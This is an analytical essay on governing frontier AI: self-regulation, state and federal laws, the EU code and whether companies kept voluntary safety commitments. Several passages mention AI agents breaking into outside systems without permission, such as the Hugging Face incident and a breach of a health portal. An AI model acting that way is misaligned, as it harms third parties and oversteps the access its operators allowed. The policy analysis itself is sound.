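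### Would the companies police each other?

An accident at one AI company can lose the others customers, so each has a reason to care how the rest behave. In the earlier example, each firm loses 2 per careless release, so with six firms, one release costs the other five a total of 10. If the careless firm gains only 3 from it, the others should together be willing to spend up to 10 to prevent it. American nuclear operators set up a common safety body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 for much this reason. A common body matters because a firm that polices the industry alone bears the whole cost and saves only its own 2.

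Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will delay selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that reputation has some influence. Yet Anthropic's leaked prospectus, as Basu describes it, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A prospectus is partly a sales document and is little evidence of how investors will react, but the company evidently didn't expect the warning to prevent the sale.

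Reputation also does little for outsiders whose trust the company doesn't need, like the third party in the Hugging Face incident. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler stresses the need to make AI labs decide in the public interest, but shared reputation does that only where the industry's interest matches the public's.

Five companies could respond to a sixth's safety failures by publishing them or expelling the company from their meetings. They could also agree to release new capabilities more slowly, but competition law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether such an agreement needs special protection or whether existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks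 the companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

The market-oriented case therefore contains a conflict. Rivals can police each other only if they are allowed to act together, which should worry anyone who shares Ferguson's fear of a cartel. They could exchange test methods and incident reports without agreeing on the pace of development, and the accord's regular meetings may turn out like that. But this would leave out the kind of pressure most likely to hurt a careless member. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

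### The questions Cato leaves open

Londoño welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. He had already raised some of them in August about the private testing framework. In *Cato's Londoño* (2026), a Cato Institute news release, he objects that nobody knows what the government evaluates, except, allegedly, the companies being tested, and that the government doesn't publish the results. He asks how people will know that the models have no major misalignment and that their developers can keep control of them. He also asks whether a lab can be liable for the damage if it makes a false safety claim and the government still approves the model.

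The accord only partly addresses the question about public knowledge. An outside auditor will examine the controls but report to a committee of the company's own board. Unless the company publishes the findings, customers will know little more than that an audit took place.

Self-regulation looks far more attractive if the courts hold developers liable for harm. Hovenkamp writes that Lina Khan, a former FTC chair and critic of large technology companies, also thinks existing law, the courts or the FTC can handle dangerous AI products. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident is now testing this view. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If such claims succeed,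 careless developers will pay damages without any new safety statute. But self-regulation will lack much of the discipline its defenders expect if the claims fail because nobody can say which law applies.

Hovenkamp doubts that lawsuits after the fact are enough. If they were, he argues, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical products. This is a fair argument for setting standards in advance, but many of those organisations are private, so it doesn't show that government has to set them.

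Cato does not oppose every statute, either. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a comment on Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, Londoño (2026) says that a federal law could help both consumers and industry if it replaced state rules with a single set. He calls a patchwork of different rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating," an objection that does not apply to a single federal law.

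### Better in principle, or better for now

Defenders of self-regulation often conflate two claims. The first is that self-regulation is better in principle, because developers will always know more than officials and concern for their reputations will keep them honest. The second is that it is better until more is known, because a law written today would probably regulate the wrong thing. Someone who believes only the second claim expects to support binding limits eventually.

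Sacks sounds closer to the first view, since he treated the accord as all that was needed. The company leaders mostly don't. Amodei called the accord "a start", Zuckerberg said it isn't "the only thing we will ever do", and its text allows for later legislation. In July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

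The arguments from expertise and shared reputation, if sound, are reasons to prefer self-regulation permanently. The difficulty of repealing binding rules is only a reason to wait, and anyone who relies on it ought to say what they are waiting to learn. Part of the answer could be whether company controls work, which auditors could find out under the accord.

If 31 December passes and some of the six have no auditor, people who think self-regulation is better in principle would have to concede a lot. Hiring an auditor requires no scientific advance and costs companies of this size very little, and the companies agreed to the date themselves. If their reputations and a public promise to the president can't get them to do that, it is hard to believe that the same pressures would make them hold back a profitable model. If the other signatories publicly pressed the late ones into complying, supporters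 of self-regulation could still argue that mutual policing had worked, if slowly. If the others said nothing, that argument would be weak too.

People who prefer self-regulation only for now could still doubt any particular limit on what AI may do. But they would have to concede that waiting was not producing the knowledge they were waiting for. They would then have little reason to oppose a law requiring outside audits and publication of the results, especially if the law had an expiry date.

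## The case for self-regulation under legal supervision

A law that required developers to hire auditors and publish the results would still let them write their own safety rules. Supporters of supervised self-regulation see this as an advantage because they think developers know best which tests and safeguards suit a model. But they want the law to make developers follow their own rules even when doing so becomes expensive.

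Some developers are willing to discuss legislation. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, a day after the White House's executive order on AI and in the same week as a draft bill from two members of Congress. A company's interest in a law that would regulate it could mean that legal supervision is workable or that the company expects it to be mild. Theories of how supervision changes behaviour help distinguish between these explanations.

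### Persuasion first, with the licence at stake

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed one such theory from the regulation of businesses such as nursing homes, and the legal scholar Ian Ayres later joined him. They picture a regulator's powers as a pyramid. At the base, where most of the work happens, inspectors try to persuade a firm to fix problems. If it doesn't, the regulator sends a warning letter, then fines the firm, prosecutes it, suspends its licence and, at the top of the pyramid, revokes it. A firm that fixes the problems goes back to the base.

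The pyramid is meant for a regulator that can't tell in advance what kind of firm it faces. Some managers want to do the right thing, and threats make them resentful and secretive. Others will exploit any inspector who relies only on persuasion. Starting gently and escalating if needed suits both. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation* that signalling the capacity to escalate "motivates cooperative problem solving at the base of the pyramid".

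The middle steps matter as much as the top one. An agency whose only power is to close a firm down will rarely use it, because closure is out of proportion to most breaches, and the firms know this. Nobody would suspend a model that millions of people use at work because its developer filed an incident report two weeks late, so in practice such an agency could not enforce its reporting deadlines.

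Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to whole industries. The state begins with self-regulation and, if that fails, moves to self-regulation with public enforcement, then to direct rules with punishments. The state stays at supervised self-regulation as long as the industry behaves. Supervised self-regulation therefore works best when binding limits are a real possibility, which is awkward for people who prefer it to those limits. A Congress that could never pass anything like the SAFE AI Act would also have less power over companies that write their own rules.

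### What makes an industry body strict

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model of financial brokers. The brokers invest money for customers, and only the broker sees how an investment turned out, so a dishonest one can report a good result as poor and keep the difference. To deter this, either someone can check reports of poor results and fine brokers who lied, or customers can offer brokers a large enough share of good results that lying isn't worthwhile.

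The brokers' own association decides how often to check. Fewer checks force customers to offer brokers larger shares, so an association that serves its members checks less often than customers would like. If it checks too rarely, customers with better uses for their money will stay away. But control over enforcement alone gives brokers who otherwise compete with one another a good deal of market power.

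The next version of the model adds a government that cares about customers. The government sees how often the association checks and can then add its own checks, which cost more because officials know less. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, calculated the gains for a simplified version in which a government check costs four times as much as the association's. Each cell lists the brokers' gain first and the customers' second.

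| Association checks | Government adds none | Government adds 32% | Government adds 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| 32% of reports | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| 67% of reports | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

If the government never acts, the association checks 32% of reports and the brokers earn 17. If the government may act, checking 32% would leave the brokers with 10, because officials would add another 32% to give customers 9 instead of 7. If the association checked nothing, officials would add 67% and the brokers would earn 8. But if the association checks 67% itself, officials do best by adding nothing, and the brokers earn 11. The association therefore roughly doubles its own checks, and the government doesn't have to inspect anyone.

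Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play this game and some variants of it for ten rounds. By the last rounds, between 50% and 60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11% expected by chance. The people playing the government nearly always chose their best reply, but those playing the association found it harder to think one move ahead. A real association with lawyers would presumably be able to do this.

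The good outcome depends on the government seeing how often the association actually checks. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, considered an association that can announce one policy and carry out another. In the table, an association that has promised to check 67% and is believed can quietly check 32% and earn its members 17 instead of 11. Officials who expect this won't believe the promise. The only stable outcome is then that the association checks nothing and the government checks 67%, which leaves brokers with 8 and customers with 6, instead of the 11 and 13 they could have had. Van Koten's fairly light remedy is for a public authority to verify that the association does what it announced and punish it if it doesn't.

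The model fits a handful of AI companies only in part. Developers can surely check their own AI systems more cheaply than officials can, as the model assumes, but other assumptions fit badly. In the model, the association is restrained by the fear of losing customers who dislike lax brokers. A pathogen outbreak would hurt people who were never customers, so an AI industry body left to itself would probably be laxer than the model predicts. The model also assumes that a check reveals the truth, whereas experts still disagreed after the biology test in the earlier example. Finally, a broker who lies for years can expect to be caught sometimes and fined, while an AI catastrophe may happen once and cost more than the company owns.

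A body with only six members can't easily discipline a member that pays a sixth of its budget and can threaten to leave. But each company also watches its five rivals closely and would be glad to report them.

The most important assumption is that the government would really step in. If it can't examine a model at all, only the first column of the table applies, and the association goes back to 32%.

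### Three state laws

California's SB 53 enacts something like van Koten's remedy, but for individual companies rather than an association. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

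Ziosi and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning behind this in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53. Legislators risk regulating too early or too late, and SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence they can use to write better laws later. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design the safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues say explicitly that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject. They also list basic matters that California still has to settle, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

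The $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the $500 million that releasing the pathogen model in the earlier example would have earned. A lawsuit could still hurt more than the penalty, because it would bring internal documents into court and give customers a reason to ask questions.

Braithwaite would also want third parties involved, besides the company and the state, because he argues that without them regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". The whistleblower protections help with this, and publication lets outside researchers compare a company's framework with what the company does. But few people can do such work. Of those who wrote the guide by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. None of this is improper, but it makes it hard to keep third parties separate from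 the companies and the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach from January 2027. Developers write the frameworks and have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Paypers puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of acting during an incident, though developers will know less about it when they report.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent third-party audits, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies as the law's main distinguishing feature. The law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require them every year, beginning in 2028. California officials are likely to learn of a broken promise from the company, a whistleblower or an accident, whereas in Illinois auditors will check whether companies keep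 their promises. If the auditors see enough and report what they find, Illinois will be closer to the game in the table, where the government could see what the association did.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act starts with statutory duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and offers a code of practice as one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. A developer that signs it still writes its own safety framework, but the code sets the structure and the European Commission's AI Office checks the result.

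A breach can cost a company much more in the EU than in California. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million. Even if the Commission caught only one breach in four, the expected fine would be $150 million. That is less than the company would earn from the pathogen release, but probably more than it would lose by delaying a few weeks for further tests.

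Large fines don't help if nobody can tell what the law requires. The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI argues that this duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It favours interpreting the definition according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

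Definitions are a wider problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's rules and others up to June 2026, finds that governments still disagree about key terms and about who should be covered. It warns that such details have often delayed legislation. These details also matter under supervised self-regulation, because a company that writes the detailed rules will also be the first to interpret the general ones.

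### The FRONTIER Act

The congressional version is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that they had published in June. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, says it divides developers into three tiers. The two higher tiers depend on a company's revenue and development spending over the previous three years.

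| Developer | Size | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size, with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations | None, but it publishes a report on each new model and tells the Commerce Department about critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | An auditor certifies that it follows its own framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | A licensed verifier judges every six months whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

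The last row goes beyond the state laws just described. A verifier who judges whether a company's framework is adequate can fail a company that kept its promises but promised very little. An auditor who checks only whether the promises were kept would have to pass it. The verifier sends its findings to the developer and to a new under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the developer can't withhold them.

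The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, but only if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Most breaches will be far less serious, so milder penalties matter. The June draft included civil penalties and injunctions for developers that fail to comply, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

King expects competition to keep the verifiers good, because each will have a track record and no developer will want one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. This is surely right, but a lenient verifier will also win business from a strict one, as with the verifiers in the MONITOR Act, unless the Commerce Department notices and takes away its licence. To notice, the department would have to judge independently which frameworks deserve to pass. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves.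 They Should Regulate Each Other*, makes this objection to licensed verifiers in general. A government that wants to know whether their results are valid has to develop and run its own tests, repeating much of the verifiers' work.

King himself points out two gaps. A company that had spent well over $10 billion on research but had nothing to sell would escape the top tier, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller models just as dangerous.

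The July version would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presented this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the override and complained that whistleblowers had no channel for reporting violations. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, it no longer overrides stronger state laws, and it is the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the July version's Republican sponsor, is not formally on the new one, possibly because it lets states go further, although Trahan says they are still talking.

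### A securities-style body

Thomas would give the job to the industry as a whole. His model is American finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has supervised self-regulating bodies since 1934. The best known today is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis also used as a model. Every brokerage firm has to join FINRA, which writes rules subject to the SEC's approval, inspects its more than 3,000 members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

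For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join an industry body. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum, which included every major American developer except xAI when he wrote in April 2026. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and fees would pay for staff at market wages. If a model scored above a set level on a biology test, its developer would have to submit further test results before releasing it. If the developer released it without doing so, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

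Self-regulation under legal supervision addresses several problems with voluntary schemes. When membership is compulsory, a careful firm no longer loses business to a careless one, as long as both are American. A statute can also permit agreements between rivals on safety standards that competition law might otherwise forbid. The agency's power to step in poses the same threat that made the brokers' association strict.

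The obvious worry is capture, and Thomas concedes that finance has had such scandals. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring seats for the public on governing boards. Thomas thinks a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, where a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. He admits that the AI companies would also be much more powerful. A supervising agency might hesitate to overrule a body whose members included several of the world's most valuable companies.

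Courts may not add much oversight. *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, finds that self-regulating bodies audited by an agency fit poorly into the ordinary system of judicial review and political oversight. The title refers to the danger that the agency will defer to the industry body and the court will then defer to the agency.

### Insurers as regulators

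Compulsory insurance could replace some government safety rules. The law would require developers to insure against the damage their models do. Insurers would write safety conditions into their policies, inspect the companies, and charge careless ones more. A developer that no insurer would accept could not operate. This appeals to people who distrust officials, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

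Insurance works only for losses that insurers can pay. Thomas reports that the entire pool of private US nuclear insurers offers policies of just $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides another layer above that. The release discussed earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion outbreak, so its expected harm is $1 billion, but a fair premium for $500 million of cover would be only $50,000. A developer that halved the danger would save $25,000 a year on its policy, less than it costs to employ one member of its safety staff.

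Insurance is more likely to reduce smaller harms, though slowly. Thomas writes that cyber insurers failed for decades to make their clients safer, and succeeded in recent years mainly by insisting on familiar precautions like installing software updates promptly. They could probably do the same for AI agents that enter other people's systems without permission. But nobody has yet established a comparable precaution for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

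### Can a developer lower its own bar?

The most damaging objection to SB 53 and similar laws is that a company can obey them by promising less. Suppose a strict promise earns a developer $5 million in goodwill, and there is a 10% chance that keeping it will mean a delay costing $100 million. If the fine for breaking the promise is $1 million, the developer makes it, then breaks it and pays the fine if keeping it would mean the delay. If the fine is $200 million, the developer would keep the promise, but the expected cost of $10 million is more than the goodwill is worth, so it doesn't make the promise. Raising the fine alone doesn't get the company to make a strict promise and keep it.

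A large fine works better if it makes the promise more valuable. Customers might give little weight to a promise that costs $1 million to break but considerable weight to one that costs $200 million. If the goodwill rose above $10 million, the developer would make the strict promise and keep it. This is plausible when a bank is choosing a supplier, but less so for pandemic risk, which hardly any customer considers when choosing a chatbot.

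Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law at least makes it visible when a developer weakens its framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and give its reasons. If several companies weaken the same clause in the same year, legislators will learn something about how companies behave when their promises are legally binding, and can move to stricter regulation. This fits the view of Ziosi and colleagues that the law should generate evidence for later policy. The reply assumes that legislators will act before the weakened clause is needed.

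Other proposals would require the frameworks to meet minimum standards. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let the commerce secretary set standards for their quality. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) goes further. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but these would have to meet federal standards. The government would examine the developers itself, with accredited private verifiers working under its supervision. Developers could choose their verifiers at first, but in the final phase the government would assign one for each type of risk, which would remove the incentive to look for a lenient one.

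A floor answers the objection but gives up much of what made the middle position attractive, because the government must now decide how much help with pathogens is too much. "Trust but verify" was designed to leave that judgement to companies until more was known. A high floor is a binding limit under which companies fill in the details, while with a low floor the objection still applies to everything above it.

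There is very little enforcement to judge any of this by. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and in November Ziosi and colleagues still described California as at the beginning of implementation. The Commission's power to fine these developers is even newer, and the other measures have not yet taken effect.

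## Whether AI companies keep voluntary safety commitments

Voluntary commitments have a longer record than the new laws. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House about their most powerful models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. If they have done so, binding limits are much less urgent.

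### The White House promises, scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

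| Promise | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% | 0 |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% | 0 |
| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
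| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | 8 |
| Secure model weights | 17% | 11 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. (This score is 23% in one of the paper's charts, because the chart gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.) Red-teaming matters most for the pathogen example, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that theirs had covered every kind of risk on the White House list.

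A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document showing that the company had kept its promise, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, and companies have decent reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. DeepSeek, which is not in this group of 16, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. It would get no credit for that work if only public documents counted.

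Suppose one company takes 24 of the 30 scored actions but publishes evidence for only 16, while another takes 16 and documents them all. Both score 53%, so the score doesn't show whether a company failed to act or only failed to publish evidence.

The scoring can also be too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling sound and images, some of them because they make no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% figure may therefore overstate or understate how much the companies did.

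A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they also do to sell them. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the promises fitted its business better.

All of this evidence is now two years old, and the companies have since replaced every model it covers.

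### Newer scorecards and the Seoul commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the most recent broad scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

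The panel graded companies against its own view of adequate safety, regardless of what they had promised, so these grades are not a follow-up measurement to the 53%. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could keep every promise and still do badly. The panel's findings about particular promises are more useful here.

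In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own threshold.

The promise to publish a framework is easy to check. Of the seven signatories the index covers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed under its former name Zhipu, had not done so 16 months after the deadline. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count twelve companies worldwide with such a framework. If their count is complete, at least four of the 16 signatories had none in March 2026.

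Pledges to pause have fared worse. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if a model comes close to a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

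### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's case is the best documented, because the company explained itself at length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

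The main reason not to pause alone, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

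Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and by the time a long laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but results this ambiguous persuade hardly anyone. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone.

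Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. He also says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing, potentially for years.

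Critics say Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes people who supported the company, or stopped criticising it, because they believed the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get that impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

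Anthropic's old policy contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund write that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", but under the second version Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that the promise was always conditional and that the revision makes this plainer. Mowshowitz answers that the old clause applied when a rival went first and Anthropic would add little to the danger, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first.

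He still thinks it was better to announce the change than to break the promise quietly later. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but changed their minds for much the same reason. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before it applied. Its policy states that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals take the lead, "has not yet arisen". The timing matters for judging Anthropic's honesty, but much less for deciding whether to rely on such promises. Supporters of binding limits would expect a company to withdraw a promise as the time to keep it approached, as Anthropic did.

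Yet Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would not have made the world safer. If so, its mistake was making the promise, and the remedy is a rule that also binds its rivals. Anthropic comes close to agreeing in its policy, which describes third-party governance of all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for strong regulation. The weak federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October seems to support their criticism.

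### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation exists. Several companies are close together at the frontier, and some have no published framework, so it may be a long time before either situation arises.

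Other developers have made similar changes. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. The reviewer also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. Reviewers worried about a general pattern of developers being free to apply their rules less strictly if competitors don't follow similar ones.

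Conditional promises can be useful, as in the two-firm example, where each firm's threat to be careless if the other was could keep both careful. But the same conditions spread failure when there are many firms. Suppose six developers near the frontier each have a 10% chance in a given year of dropping a safeguard for reasons of their own. If each has promised unconditionally to keep it, each promise has a 90% chance of lasting the year. If each would instead drop the safeguard as soon as any other did, the least reliable developer could lead all the others to drop it too, and the chance that each promise lasts the year falls to 0.9⁶, or 53%.

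### Where voluntary commitments have worked

Defenders of self-regulation can point to how fast safety frameworks spread. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones without any law requiring it. Some companies also copied Anthropic's use of classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that five more Chinese companies signed an updated set of safety commitments in July 2025. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels then drew on these frameworks to write their own rules.

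At least one of these promises led a company to do substantial work. Anthropic had committed to stronger protection against misuse once its models could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. It introduced that protection in May 2025, although it could not tell whether its models had reached that threshold. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without a policy very much like this one. The work involved many departments, and the classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests, which annoyed customers. Anthropic describes the burden as reasonable, but no one outside the company knows how large it was.

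In the same month, Anthropic narrowed another part of the standard. It amended a footnote so that protection of the model weights no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but the company reached that conclusion just as the requirement took effect.

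Outside review has also led to some changes. Readers of version 3.0 found two passages unclear, and Anthropic rewrote both within six weeks. One now states that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic says the rewrites did not significantly change the policy. Williams and Freund had also complained that the policy required independent review of the company's risk reports only under narrow conditions. Later in April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. It is unclear whether the complaint influenced this change.

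Scorecards also seem to prompt companies to disclose information. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Five of the nine companies answered the next survey, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

Companies sometimes hold back a model without having promised to. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and it offered the public a successor with safeguards only in June. It did this even though the February revision had removed cyber operations from its policy. Someone who tracks only kept and broken promises can therefore miss good conduct as well as bad.

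### Why companies fall short, and what would help

Vague wording explains much of the companies' record on the White House commitments. Companies promised to "protect children" and to empower their safety teams, but nobody had defined what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues' two scorers, working from the same documents, disagreed on almost a quarter of their first judgements. Drafters can easily reduce this vagueness by stating the goal and the evidence that would show it has been met. This works well for a promise to publish a framework by a given date, but less well for a promise about a dangerous capability. Anthropic's thresholds, for example, turned out to be ambiguous even to the people who wrote them.

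The White House also set up no way to check what the companies did. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for overseeing AI and gave the voluntary commitments a failing grade on accountability. Companies disclose what they choose, no independent forum can make them justify a decision, and no one can impose consequences. The US regulator of medical devices got the top rating. These ratings are one person's judgements. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but much of what the public knows about broken rules still comes from the companies themselves. In 2024, for example, Anthropic volunteered that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

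Monitoring would help with promises like these. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it has done about each commitment. Anthropic already has a web page that does roughly this. Publishing details of how model weights are secured might help thieves, so an auditor could inspect the protections and publish only its conclusion.

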